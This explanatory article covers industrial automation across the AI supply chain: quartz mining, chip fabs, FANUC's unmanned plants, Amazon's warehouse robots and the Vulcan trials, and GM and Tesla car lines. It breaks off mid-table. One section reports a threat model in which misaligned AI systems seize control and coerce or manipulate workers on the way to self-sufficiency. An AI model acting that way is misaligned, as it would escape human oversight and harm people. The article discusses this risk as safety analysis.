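# Robots and the removal of human labour from factories, chip plants and power systems

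## What it means for industry to run without people

Industrial automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. It includes conveyors, programmed robot arms and the software that schedules a whole plant. In a few factories, machines make parts all night with nobody on the floor. No major industry runs entirely without people, including the one behind artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems run on computer chips, which need electricity, and people still help to make, install and repair the equipment that produces the chips and the electricity.

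The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI systems: mines, materials, chip factories and their tools, data centres, power supply and the robots that serve them. Globaia, an organisation that maps the stack, counts 109 stages with 213 dependencies between them. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

### One chip, from the mine to the power line

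Making a chip takes two kinds of rock. The chip's silicon comes from ordinary silica such as quartzite, which is abundant. The other rock is a very pure quartz that manufacturers fuse into crucibles. They grow silicon ingots in the crucibles and slice the ingots into wafers, but the quartz itself does not end up in the chip. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary (Goodin, 2026), finds no economic substitute for this quartz in most of its uses. Two companies produce it in the United States, both around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. They crush, wash, scrub and sort the rock, then treat it further with physical, chemical and heat processes.

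Staff profiles and job advertisements give some idea of who does this work. The worker in The Quartz Corp's *From minerals to magic* began as a flotation operator, running equipment that separates minerals in a froth. The maintenance supervisor in The Quartz Corp's *Meet Hogan from Maintenance* (2023) has a crew of 12 to keep the plant going. Sibelco's *Technician Lab* advertises for someone to analyse samples from the neighbouring company's plant. Hurricane Helene, which shut both mines in 2024, drew attention to other jobs that few people normally notice. Sibelco's site had only minor damage, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*, but it still needed clean-up, repairs and above all electricity. The line workers in Hunterbrook's *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE* were putting the power lines back up while the substation was still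 down.

Electric furnaces turn silica into silicon metal. Chemical plants refine a small part of that into polysilicon, the far purer material that chipmakers need, according to USGS's *Silicon Statistics and Information*. At the chemical company Wacker, operators open the reactors, harvest the polysilicon, reassemble the reactors and log the downtime. A separate crew maintains the mechanical and electrical systems, including pumps, compressors and wiring. Hemlock Semiconductor, a polysilicon maker in Michigan, draws on more than 1,350 employees and contractors and calls its production and maintenance staff its "backbone", according to its *Join Our Talent Community*. At the end of 2024, another American facility announced that it would stop making polysilicon because it had failed to reach the quality and volume its customer required, as Schnebele reports in *Silicon* (2026).

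A few companies, of which Nvidia is the best known, design AI chips. Most send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), according to the research group Epoch AI. TSMC runs fabs, factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Machines process the wafers, technicians service the machines, and engineers tune them. People disagree about how much chipmaking depends on these workers. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, considers what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the work relies on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. His estimate is an intuition, since he says he doesn't know the chip industry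 well enough to hold a strong view. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, replies that firms will train AI systems on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that capable systems will recover it by trial and error.

At packaging plants, operators and technicians then tend the machines that cut the wafer into separate chips, test them and mount them with their electrical connections. At the data centre, technicians install the servers, run the cables and replace failed parts. Electricians, power-plant operators and line crews keep the electricity flowing.

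### What a lights-out factory removes

People in factories, chip plants and power systems do roughly eight kinds of work. They operate machines, move material into and between them, and inspect what comes out. They also install equipment, maintain it on a schedule and repair it when it breaks. Others supervise this work or design the product and the process.

A lights-out factory is a factory, or part of one, that runs its normal production with nobody on the floor. People may still maintain, supply and supervise it. The work it eliminates is mostly operating and feeding machines, along with some inspection.

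FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controls, is the usual example of industry running without people. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, described a FANUC system for 720 hours (30 days) of continuous, unattended production. Other writers had credited the robots, but Kusuda thought they had overlooked the equipment that moved material in and out, without which the robots would have had nothing to work on. At FANUC's Tsukuba plant, which opened in 2018, robots pick jumbled raw workpieces out of bins, load them into machining cells and remove the rough edges afterwards, and driverless carts link the stages. When a camera fails to find a part, the cell tries again instead of waiting for a person. But FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* lists visual inspection and screw inspection as work the company still finds difficult to automate.

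FANUC's machining halls can run unmanned through nights and weekends, according to its *Introduction of Factories*. In other buildings, workers assemble heavy units with collaborative robots, which are designed to share a workspace with people. FANUC has also started to automate some of the upkeep. *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant where machines supply the cutting fluid and change the jaws that grip a part in a lathe. *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a cabinet plant where devices clean the dies, though the stated goal for its newest line is to run for long periods "with minimal staff". People still do preventive maintenance (scheduled cleaning, part replacement and recalibration before anything fails), high-level programming and supervision, according to the trade outlet Industrial Automation India. FANUC sells robots, and its accounts of its own plants give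 neither staff numbers nor a count of interventions, the times when a person must help, correct, restart or repair a machine.

Automation percentages need the same care. *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing is fully automated "in key stages", but that people load components into the machines that populate the circuit boards and move assembled phones to the packing equipment. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* gives Xiaomi's figure for the whole line as 81%, with people kept on for supervision and maintenance. Both descriptions can be true because they cover different stages, and neither measures how many people the factory needs to keep running.

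Yamafuji (2009), in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, found that a plant could automate all its direct work and still need support staff to fix small failures. He visited seven plants at seven companies to study one of the most frequent failures, the brief stoppage of an assembly line when a part feeds badly. After experiments on a pilot line, he was confident that intelligent robots could replace the support staff. FANUC's automatic retries do a little of that work, but seventeen years after the paper, the best-known unmanned factories still have people available to fix problems.

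Installation, maintenance and repair are harder to automate than routine operation. *The AI industrial explosion*, an essay series on automated growth, treats them as a separate and more difficult problem, though they make up only about 6% of the labour. Breakdowns are irregular, the repairer has to work around whatever is already in place, and the job often takes dexterity in a cramped space. A factory without workers may also depend on staffed sites elsewhere for its raw materials, spare parts and electricity.

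### Self-sufficient AI and the three thresholds

The extreme case is an AI industry with no people in it. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines this as AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that could survive, multiply and grow indefinitely if every human died. Cotra points out that just to keep running, such systems would have to direct robots to repair and eventually replace the power plants, buildings and chips. To multiply, they could at first use better software to run more copies on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would need new mines, wafers, fabs, data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for whatever became scarce.

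The definition counts only automation that is already in place. An AI system capable of running power plants would not count as self-sufficient if people still ran them, because if those people died, the system might not manage to build and deploy robots before the grid failed. It is less clear where the stack ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, objected that somebody also has to mine the ores and run the logistics, which makes it very hard to separate the chips and energy behind AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra did not offer a boundary, but answered that general-purpose robots would have to do the many upstream jobs that nobody has a strong incentive to automate one by one.

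Self-sufficiency is distant, and an industry can change a great deal before reaching it. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later set out three thresholds that apply to any sector. All three depend on how far output would fall if the people, or the machines, were removed. If *Y* is the output of people and machines together, *M* is what the machines would produce alone and *H* is what the people would produce alone, then removing the people reduces output by a fraction 1 − *M*/*Y*, and removing the machines reduces it by 1 − *H*/*Y*.

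- Adequacy: machines alone produce something, however little (*M* > 0).
- Parity: losing the machines hurts more than losing the people (*M* > *H*).
- Supremacy: removing the people raises output (*M* > *Y*).

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Cotra estimates that if farmers had to give up their tractors and harvesters and work like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. But if the farmers disappeared, the tractors would sit idle and output would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. A large rise in output per worker, which farming has had, is therefore poor evidence that machines can do without the workers. Chess is at the other extreme, since a computer playing alone beats a team of computer and human. An industry can reach parity while people are still better at many of the subtasks.

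Adequacy will be hard to observe when machines first reach it. Cotra argues that nobody would hand over AI research when machines could only barely keep it going. This applies even more strongly to a fab, since no owner would send the staff home to find out whether output fell by 95% or by 100%. Adequacy also depends on how long the people stay away. A machining cell that runs unattended from Friday to Monday is adequate for a weekend, but it would presumably fail over a year with nobody to bring metal or replace a worn spindle.

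### Why the remaining people matter

Dependence on human labour limits what an AI system could do against people. Cotra studies the risk that AI systems with goals at odds with humanity's might seize control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But Cotra argues that AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. Dependence therefore protects against extinction much better than against loss of control, and Cotra warns against waiting until AI systems are self-sufficient to put safeguards in place.

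It also matters how many people the machines need, and which ones. Cotra guesses that they need tens of millions today. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough to keep them running. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway stage in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them what to do with their hands. Lee accepts that this could come well before full automation but doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, because the remaining jobs are scattered and people would have to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies a material.

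Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep governments accountable. A state whose machines supplied both its revenue and its army could ignore its people, as some rulers of oil-rich states already do.

Labour also limits how fast industry can grow. Binder observes that factories can make more machines but not more workers, so beyond a certain point a new factory would have nobody to staff it. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the reinvestment goes on replacing worn-out equipment. If machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, the labour limit would disappear. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed economic models of that case and found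 that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

Industry can grow without automating every job. If people must still do one task in 20, Binder calculates, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could do the twentieth. More generally, if a share *r* of the original human work remains after automation (the residual labour), the same workforce can support 1/*r* times the output. This assumes that freed workers can do the remaining jobs and can get to them, which is reasonable for loading boxes but much less so for the fault-finding done by a few thousand fab specialists. The assumption would be more plausible there if, as *The AI industrial explosion* claims, AI instruction can make newcomers productive at unfamiliar manual work with little training.

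No one has tested what happens when a whole industry runs without people, so the evidence is indirect, and each kind is relevant to a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Operating records from warehouses, car plants, fabs and power systems | Which jobs do machines already do in normal production, and who is still there? |
| Pilots of humanoid robots | Can a general-purpose robot do a given job in a real workplace, how fast, and with how much help? |
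| Laboratory tests | What can a robot do under controlled conditions, and how often does it fail? |
| Statistical studies | Do employers that add robots end up with fewer workers? |
| Task inventories | How much of the work needs hands, and in what surroundings? |
| Growth models | How fast could output grow if machines did all the work? |
| Forecasts | When do informed people expect this, and how well have such predictions done before? |

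## Warehouse robots: what operating records show

The online retailer Amazon runs more mobile robots than any other company, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*. It publishes a good deal about them, mostly in its own announcements. The warehouse it opened in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024 is the best one in which to follow an order, because Amazon put new machines into every main stage of the work there. Amazon says the building has five floors, room for more than 30 million items and a planned staff of 2,500.

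### One order through Shreveport

Before anyone can order an item, someone has to unpack it and put it away, which warehouse staff call stowing. At Amazon's site in Wilmington, Delaware, people unload the pallets, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots at its massive Delaware fulfillment*. The Shreveport site keeps much of its stock in Sequoia, a multilevel container storage system. Mobile robots carry the containers to workstations, where employees put items in or take them out without having to stretch or crouch.

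When an order comes in, the robots bring the right container to an employee. If the item is on a shelving unit (a "pod"), a drive unit named Hercules brings the whole pod, and a stronger one named Titan does the same for bulky goods. According to Amazon, employees then pick out the item. A robot arm named Sparrow, which has a camera and suction cups, also moves individual items, but only from one container to another to bring the parts of an order together.

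Machines do part of the packing. One measures the order, makes a paper bag to fit and seals it. At Wilmington, people pack the boxes by hand and a machine applies the shipping label.

From there to the truck, machines do most of the handling. An arm named Robin lifts each package off a conveyor and sets it on a small drive unit. Another arm, Cardinal, picks packages of up to 50 pounds from a pile, reads their labels and stacks them in carts. Proteus, a mobile robot that can drive safely among people, takes the carts to the loading dock, where people load the truck. Del Rey (2024), in *Inside Amazon’s massive robot rollout*, saw them doing this at a site near Nashville, and Wilmington's manager describes the same arrangement.

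People also keep the robots running. Del Rey's tour started late because staff were fixing a robotic system that had failed. Inside, he saw a worker using a joystick to steer a drive unit that had stopped. Only authorised specialists may enter the areas where Hercules and Titan run, so one of them has to attend any breakdown there.

Visits in 2026 found much the same division of work. According to *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026), the site in Kent, Washington, can handle more than a million items a day with Hercules units, pods, automatic packing machines and employees at workstations. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that hundreds of robots carry goods and sort packages at Tracy, California, and that the staff now do more monitoring, maintenance and fault-finding.

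### Why robots moved the shelves first

Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made shelf-carrying robots, in 2012. Until then, Amazon's pickers had walked 10 to 20 miles a day between the shelves. Kiva's engineers could remove the walking because they controlled almost everything around the robots. They marked the floor with a grid of codes, kept people off it and gave the robots only standard shelving pods to carry. The robots needed no information about what was on the shelves.

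Del Rey reports that once employees no longer had to walk, Amazon expected them to pick more items an hour, so they repeated the same movements more often. A 2025 study in the journal *ILR Review* found 40% fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones but 77% more minor injuries from repetitive strain, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026).

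Picking items from a pod is harder for a robot than carrying the pod. One warehouse may stock more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time. Each pod has dozens of small fabric bins, with unrelated items packed tightly behind elastic bands. A robot can almost never take one out without touching the others, and engineers had traditionally built industrial robots to avoid unexpected contact.

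The robot that won Amazon's 2016 picking contest handled about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that picking from cluttered piles had only recently become reliable enough for large-scale use. The paper describes the Robin arms, which have an easier job than an employee at a pod. Robin can start with whichever package looks easiest to lift, while the employee has to pick the particular item ordered, which may be at the back of a bin. Gravity also helps Robin, because it tends to keep neighbouring packages in place when suction lifts one straight up.

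A warehouse can also make picking easier by changing how it stores things. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) takes one of its laboratory tasks from a 2020 account of the British online grocer Ocado. In that account, each bin brought to an employee held only one kind of grocery, and the employee counted the right number into a delivery bag. The employee still picked by hand, but didn't have to search for an item or tell it apart from others in the bin, which is a large part of the difficulty at Amazon.

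### The Vulcan trials

Vulcan is Amazon's attempt to automate work at the pods. Its arms have sensors that measure how hard they push, so the software can let them touch things and stop them before they do damage. One version stows items and another picks them, and Amazon's engineers have published trials of both.

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person takes each item out of its tote, checks it for damage, holds back unsuitable goods such as liquids and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person feeds three robot cells. Each cell holds up to 32 waiting items, photographs a pod and matches the items to gaps in it. One arm hooks the pod's elastic bands aside. A second arm slides in a thin metal plank, pushes the contents over if necessary and feeds the new item into the space from a gripper with conveyor belts in its jaws.

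The engineers had people check the outcome of 100,000 consecutive attempts in a working warehouse. The robots succeeded 85.9% of the time. In another 9.3% of attempts, the robot failed to insert the item but kept hold of it, and the cell returned it to the queue, so the only loss was time. The remaining 4.8% were defects that a person should fix. Most of these were items that had fallen on the floor, and only 0.2% of all attempts damaged anything. Success depended heavily on how full the bin was. The robots succeeded 91% of the time when the item could go straight into free space or on top of something, but 67% when they first had to sweep other things aside.

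In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, and people on the same floor stowed 243. A planning model trained on the robots' results raised their rate by about 7% in a separate test.

One person feeding three cells, each stowing 224 items an hour, keeps 672 items an hour moving, compared with 243 for a person stowing by hand. By this rough estimate, the items the robots can take need about 36% of the original labour. The engineers designed the system for 80% of items. If people stowed the other 20% at their usual pace, about half of the original labour would remain.

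That estimate leaves out repairs and cleaning up. If the defect rate in the 100,000 attempts also applied in March, each cell would have caused about 13 defects an hour. At a minute each, the defects from three cells would take about 38 minutes of a person's time every hour, although human stowers presumably drop things too. Hudson and colleagues concluded that using the robots more widely would require a disproportionate effort to reduce defects. The robots had stowed over 500,000 items, a number that Amazon's employees stow by hand in less than 20 minutes.

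In the much smaller picking trial, described in *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues ran a single station for about six hours a day on weekdays from October 2024 to March 2025. Software screened photographs of the bins beforehand and left people the items it couldn't identify, items behind or under something else, and items with no good surface for a suction cup.

Between January and March the station received 6,561 requests that had passed the screening. It rejected 19.4% of them after the pod arrived, mostly because the software found no safe way to take hold of the item. It attempted 5,157 picks and succeeded in 90.9%. The paper emphasises this per-attempt rate, but the robot delivered the item for only about 71% of those 6,561 requests. Before the engineers added the screening, the software failed to plan a pick for more than 60% of requests.

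In most of the failed attempts the robot missed the item, but in about a quarter it pulled out something else as well. The warehouse software reassigned failed requests to manual stations. This kept orders moving, but a mobile robot then had to carry the pod across the floor to a person, and too many of those trips could cause congestion.

When Amazon announced Vulcan, it said the robot worked about as fast as its employees and could handle about 75% of the types of item it stocks. The stowing trial supports the claim about speed. The picking trial doesn't settle it. 12,000 requests over six months is only about 16 an hour, but the engineers spent much of that time connecting the station to the warehouse's software and fixing faults.

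Amazon next planned to add 30 stowing robots to the six in its pilot at Spokane, Washington, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*. Robots would do most of the work on the highest and lowest shelves, leaving people the middle ones and anything awkward. This would save people from climbing stepladders, and Hudson and colleagues estimated that having robots fill just the top rows would make human stowers 4.5% faster. By March 2026, a large stowing system stood in the middle of one floor at Garner, North Carolina, according to QOSHE's *What will the robot jobs apocalypse look like?* (2026).

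In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated arms that picked, stowed and consolidated items at one workstation. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) reported that it was already in a South Carolina building, where it could handle about 75% of item types. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the announcement saying that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but will reuse the underlying technology. Amazon has also tested humanoid robots, but the machines in regular use are still mostly wheeled carriers and fixed arms.

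### A million robots and 1.5 million people

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025, up from about 750,000 when Shreveport opened. At the same time it introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that directs robot traffic and, according to GeekWire, makes the robots' travel 10% more efficient. *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) roughly estimates the fleet at "well over a million, maybe even 1.5 million" by November 2026. Amazon's annual report for 2025 still listed more than 1.5 million employees, according to 凤凰网. The robot count is a poor guide to how much human work the fleet replaces, because it counts a shelf carrier and a robot arm as one each.

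Amazon also says robots play a role in completing 75% of customer orders. In 2024 Del Rey reported what appears to be the same figure, but described it as the share of orders that come from a building with robots in it. Under either definition, an order counts even if a robot only carried the shelf and people did everything else.

Wilmington, for example, has about 6,000 robots, and robots sort about 80% of its packages, yet people still unload, pick, pack and load. WHYY reports that the site handles about 5 million products a week and has 4,500 people inside "at any given time". Keeping that many there around the clock would take more staff than Amazon has in all of Delaware. If 4,500 is instead the total workforce, and each person works 40 hours a week, each product takes roughly two minutes of human work, or a little over. If all 9,500 of Amazon's Delaware employees worked full time at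 the site, the figure would be about four and a half minutes. Stowing an item by hand takes about 15 seconds at the speed in the Vulcan trial, so a robot that did all the stowing would remove about a tenth of the labour or less.

Amazon's average staffing per building fell to about 670 people in 2024, the lowest in at least 16 years, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by GeekWire. Robots don't explain all of the fall, because Amazon has also opened many small delivery depots that need few people (Fortune, 2025). The large robotic buildings still employ many people. Besides the 2,500 at Shreveport, Amazon plans more than 1,000 at a new robotic site in Australia, according to *Inside Amazon's $536M Robotic Warehouse Where Humans Still Run the Show* (Ofonagoro, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026).

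In the same analysis, packages shipped per employee rose from 175 a year to nearly 3,870 in a decade, which GeekWire credits to automation. Multiplied by the number of staff, the later figure gives about 6 billion packages. The earlier one gives only about 40 million, because Amazon had roughly 230,000 employees in 2015. Amazon was certainly shipping far more than that by then. GeekWire doesn't define the count, but the most likely explanation is that it covers only packages Amazon delivered itself, and that in 2015 most packages went through carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service. If so, much of the 22-fold rise reflects the growth of Amazon's own delivery network. Robots could hardly explain a rise that large, since Amazon estimates that the machines at Shreveport and similar buildings will improve productivity by about 25%.

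Robots do create some jobs. Amazon says that buildings like Shreveport need 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering, but few employees work in those roles. According to Silicon Canals, about 100 of the 2,500 employees at one heavily automated warehouse oversee robots. If those 100 are the maintenance crew after a 30% increase, about 23 jobs were added.

### What Amazon plans for its workforce

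When Shreveport opened, Amazon said publicly that it expected its headcount to keep growing as it installed more of these robots. A year later, The New York Times reported on internal documents about how much hiring automation would let Amazon avoid. *What will the robot jobs apocalypse look like?* summarises the reported figures as more than 160,000 people by 2027 and about 600,000 over the following years.

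Amazon can avoid 600,000 hires without laying anyone off if its sales grow and its workforce doesn't. It could even add some staff and still carry out most of the plan, so the public statement and the documents don't strictly contradict each other. Some coverage nevertheless treated this as a plan to dismiss people, such as the headline of Nusca (2025), *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*. So far the record fits the documents better than the public statement, since total staff has stayed at a little over 1.5 million since 2024 while the robot fleet has grown by at least a third. Amazon's chief technologist has since refused to guarantee that all the jobs will remain, according to Church, in *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*.

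Even complete success would leave Amazon far from a lights-out warehouse. Its chief technologist, Tye Brady, told Del Rey that this was "not even close" to being his goal. About 1.2 million Amazon employees work in its warehouses. If they did work that would otherwise have needed 1.8 million people, the labour needed per package would fall by a third. The 25% productivity gain that Amazon expects from buildings like Shreveport would cut it by a fifth.

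## Car factories: what production records show

General Motors (GM) began using the first industrial robot in 1961, half a century before Amazon began using robots. It unloaded hot metal parts from a casting machine in New Jersey. Carmaking is now one of the most heavily automated industries, yet a large car plant still employs thousands of people. Most of the production workers are in final assembly, the last stage.

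### From sheet metal to finished car

A car starts in the stamping shop, where presses bend flat sheets of steel or aluminium into doors, roofs and floors. Robots or mechanical transfers move each sheet from one press to the next. People bring in the metal, maintain the dies, look for flaws and, in many plants, stack the finished panels in racks.

In the body shop, clamps hold the panels in exact positions while robot arms make several thousand spot welds. People load some small brackets, adjust the fit of the doors and fix the machines. The paint shop then dips the body in tanks that clean it and protect it from rust, and robots spray on the colour. People seal the seams that robots can't reach, sand out specks and inspect the finish.

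In final assembly, workers add nearly everything else, including the wiring, carpets, dashboard, glass and seats.

The best comparison of these shops uses data from 1989. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) draws on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology survey of about 90 car plants, which measured the share of direct production steps that machines did. The survey left out stamping, where machines already did almost all the forming.

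| Plants | Welding | Painting | Final assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 86% | 55% | 2% |
| American-owned, in North America | 76% | 34% | 1% |
| In Europe | 77% | 38% | 3% |

Carmakers now commonly report more than 90% automation in the body shop, and robots do most of the spraying. They usually report 10% or less for final assembly. They don't all measure automation the same way, so these newer figures are only a rough guide.

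The survey also found that a plant's automation percentage was a poor guide to how much labour it needed. Machines did 48% of steps at the most automated plant, in Europe, but that plant needed 70% more human effort for the same standard tasks than the most efficient plant, in Japan, where machines did 34%.

### Why final assembly resists

Welding suits robots because the parts are stiff and clamps hold them in the same place every time. A wiring harness, the branching bundle of cables that runs through a car, has no fixed shape. A worker can pull it through a hole, feel where it has snagged and push its connectors into place. A robot has to find each loose end first, and the cable may move again when the robot touches it. Carpets, hoses and rubber door seals cause similar problems.

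Much of the work is also inside the car body, where the roof and pillars are by then in the way. A person can lean in through a door opening and work around a corner by touch, but a large robot arm may not have room to turn. The next car on the line may need a different harness, seat or sunroof. A worker reads the build sheet and picks up the right part, whereas an automated station needs a way to supply, recognise and fit every variant.

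Tight fits are also difficult for robots. Small errors in the panels and parts add up, so a bolt hole may be a millimetre or two from its position in the drawing. People correct for this without much thought, but a robot needs a sensor to detect the error and a program to adjust for it.

Even small failure rates cause frequent faults on a long line. Suppose a line has 100 automated stations, and each works correctly 999 times in 1,000. A car then has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of passing all of them without a fault. At one car a minute, a fault would occur roughly every ten minutes. Yamafuji studied brief stoppages of this kind.

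Carmakers are trying out humanoid robots, but mostly to sort and carry parts rather than fit them, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

### General Motors in the 1980s

Roger Smith, who ran GM from 1981 to 1990, hoped to overtake Japanese carmakers with better technology. GM formed a robot-making joint venture with FANUC in 1982 and spent tens of billions of dollars on plants and equipment over the decade. Its showpiece was Detroit-Hamtramck Assembly, which opened in 1985 to build Cadillacs and other large cars. The plant had about 260 robots for welding, painting and assembly, and driverless carts to deliver parts.

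Press accounts from the time describe painting robots that sprayed each other instead of the cars, and other robots that damaged the cars or fitted the wrong parts. When a machine stopped, the line often had to wait for a specialist. Months after opening, the plant was building about half the 60 cars an hour GM had planned. GM sent some cars to an old Cadillac plant across town for repainting.

GM cut its robot orders in 1986, and the joint venture laid off staff. At Hamtramck, GM eventually took out some of the automation and gave the work back to people.

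GM also reopened a troubled plant in Fremont, California, in 1984, with Toyota as its partner, and called it NUMMI. Toyota managed the plant, rehired many of the old workers and installed much less new machinery than Hamtramck had. Womack and colleagues compared NUMMI with an ordinary GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. For the same set of tasks, Framingham needed 31 hours of labour per car and NUMMI needed 19. Framingham's cars also had three times as many defects.

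The comparison shows that GM could have saved a great deal of labour by organising the work better, but it doesn't measure what the robots at Hamtramck cost or saved, because Framingham wasn't one of GM's robot plants. Toyota's workers could stop the line when something went wrong and were expected to find the cause. GM added complicated machines at Hamtramck before it had solved the simpler problems in its production system.

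### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla bought the Fremont plant in 2010, after NUMMI closed. For the Model 3, its first mass-market car, Elon Musk wanted a factory so dense with robots that he called it an "alien dreadnought". Production began in July 2017. Tesla aimed to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year, but it built 2,425 in the entire last quarter.

One bottleneck was at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. The automated line for assembling battery modules didn't work, so people assembled them by hand while engineers rewrote the software and rebuilt part of the line. Tesla later flew in new equipment from its automation subsidiary in Germany.

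Tesla built a complicated network of conveyors at Fremont to carry parts to the assembly line. Musk told CBS in April 2018 that the network had not worked and that Tesla had removed it.

Another machine was meant to lay fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack, but it had trouble picking up the soft, fluffy material. Musk later said that he had tried to improve the robot and speed it up before he asked what the mats were for. The battery team told him they reduced noise, and the noise team told him they prevented fires. Tesla recorded the sound in a car with the mats and in one without, and nobody could hear a difference. Tesla removed the mats, so it no longer needed the robot.

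In March 2018, Max Warburton and Toni Sacconaghi, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein, argued that automating final assembly would have been a poor investment even if it had worked. They estimated it might save about $150 of labour per car. But Tesla had spent over $4,000 more than a normal carmaker for each car of annual capacity, which is more than $550 per car when spread over seven years of production.

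Tesla built 5,031 Model 3s in the last week of June 2018, about six months behind schedule. To reach that rate, it had put up a large tent beside the factory and installed another assembly line inside that used simpler equipment and a lot of manual work.

Musk called the excessive automation his own mistake and wrote that "Humans are underrated." He later turned the lesson into five steps: question the requirement, delete the part if possible, simplify what is left, speed it up, and only then automate it. He said he had gone through these steps in reverse with the mats.

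Neither failure proves that robots can never do final assembly. Robots in 2017 mostly repeated programmed motions. Few had machine vision, and even fewer of GM's did. But Tesla started to redesign the car rather than wait for robots that could assemble a conventional one.

### Changing the car to suit the machines

The first big change was casting. Tesla makes the rear underbody of the Model Y from one or two large aluminium castings, while the Model 3's had about 70 separate pieces. A very large press injects molten metal into a mould, and the part comes out almost complete. According to Musk, this let Tesla remove about 300 robots from the body shop. Xiaomi later adopted the method for its SU7 car and says one casting replaces 72 parts and 840 welds.

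Large castings reduce labour less than those numbers suggest, because robots already did nearly all of the welding. The castings mainly reduce the need for machines, floor space and maintenance. In 2024 Reuters reported that Tesla had dropped a plan to cast almost the entire underbody in one piece.

The "unboxed" process, which Tesla presented in March 2023, deals with final assembly more directly. A conventional plant welds a complete body, paints it and then has people fit the interior through the door openings. Many plants take the doors off first and put them back on later. In the unboxed process, Tesla builds and fits out the front, rear, sides and floor as separate modules, then joins them at the end. A robot can lower seats onto the open floor instead of reaching into a closed body. Teams or machines can also work on several modules at once.

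Tesla said in 2023 that this would make factories over 40% smaller and could halve production costs. The Cybercab, a two-seat driverless taxi, is the first car it has built this way. Tesla now says the line is half the usual size, according to *Tesla собирает Cybercab по-новому* (Jin, 2026), and Musk says the system can build cars more than five times as fast as the traditional method.

The design makes the modules' fit more important. If a side panel is slightly too long, the error can show up in the bare body at a conventional plant, before the interior goes in. At an unboxed plant, it may show up only when the finished modules are joined, with carpets and wiring already inside.

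Some of the simplification comes from the car's design rather than the production process. The Cybercab has two seats, and most versions have no steering wheel or pedals, so there is less to install. Its gold colour goes into the plastic body panels during moulding, according to *Tesla Cybercabs Are Facing An Unexpected Limitation That's Slowing Down Production* (Loynds, 2026). That removes much of the work of a conventional paint shop.

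### The Cybercab line in Texas

Tesla built the first Cybercab without a steering wheel in February 2026 and began continuous production in April, as Electrek (2026) reported. Musk expected output to be very slow at first and to grow quickly towards the end of the year.

Musk has set extreme targets for cycle time, the time between one finished car and the next. Fortune (2025) reported a goal of one Cybercab every five seconds, when Tesla's Shanghai plant was completing a Model Y every 33 seconds. At a shareholder meeting covered by InsideEVs, Musk gave a target of less than ten seconds and a theoretical output of up to 5 million cars a year. To build 5 million cars a year, a single line would have to finish one every 6.3 seconds without stopping.

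Invezz's *Tesla Cybertruck production cut* (2026) gives the Cybercab line's installed capacity as more than 125,000 vehicles a year. Actual production is far lower. Tesla reports its output in two categories, and it built 7,004 vehicles outside the Model 3 and Model Y category in the third quarter of 2026. For comparison, the table converts each figure to an hourly average, counting every hour of the year.

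| Target or record | Average time per car | Cars per year |
|---|---|---|
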